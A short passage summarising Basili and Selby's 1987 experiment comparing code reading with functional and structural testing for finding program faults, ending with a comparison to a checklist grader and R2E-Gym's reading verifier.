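In a 1987 experiment, Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared code reading with two kinds of testing by having 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. For code reading, participants worked out from the source what each part did, then compared this with the specification. For functional testing, they chose inputs based on the specification. For structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement in the program run. The professionals found the most faults by reading, but among the students, reading had no advantage over functional testing. Reading found more interface faults, such as one part of a program misusing data from another, while functional testing found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. Participants estimated the share of faults they had found most accurately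 when reading and least accurately when doing functional testing. The readers had the code and the specification but not the author's account of how the program came to be written, so they resemble the checklist grader more than they resemble R2E-Gym's reading verifier.
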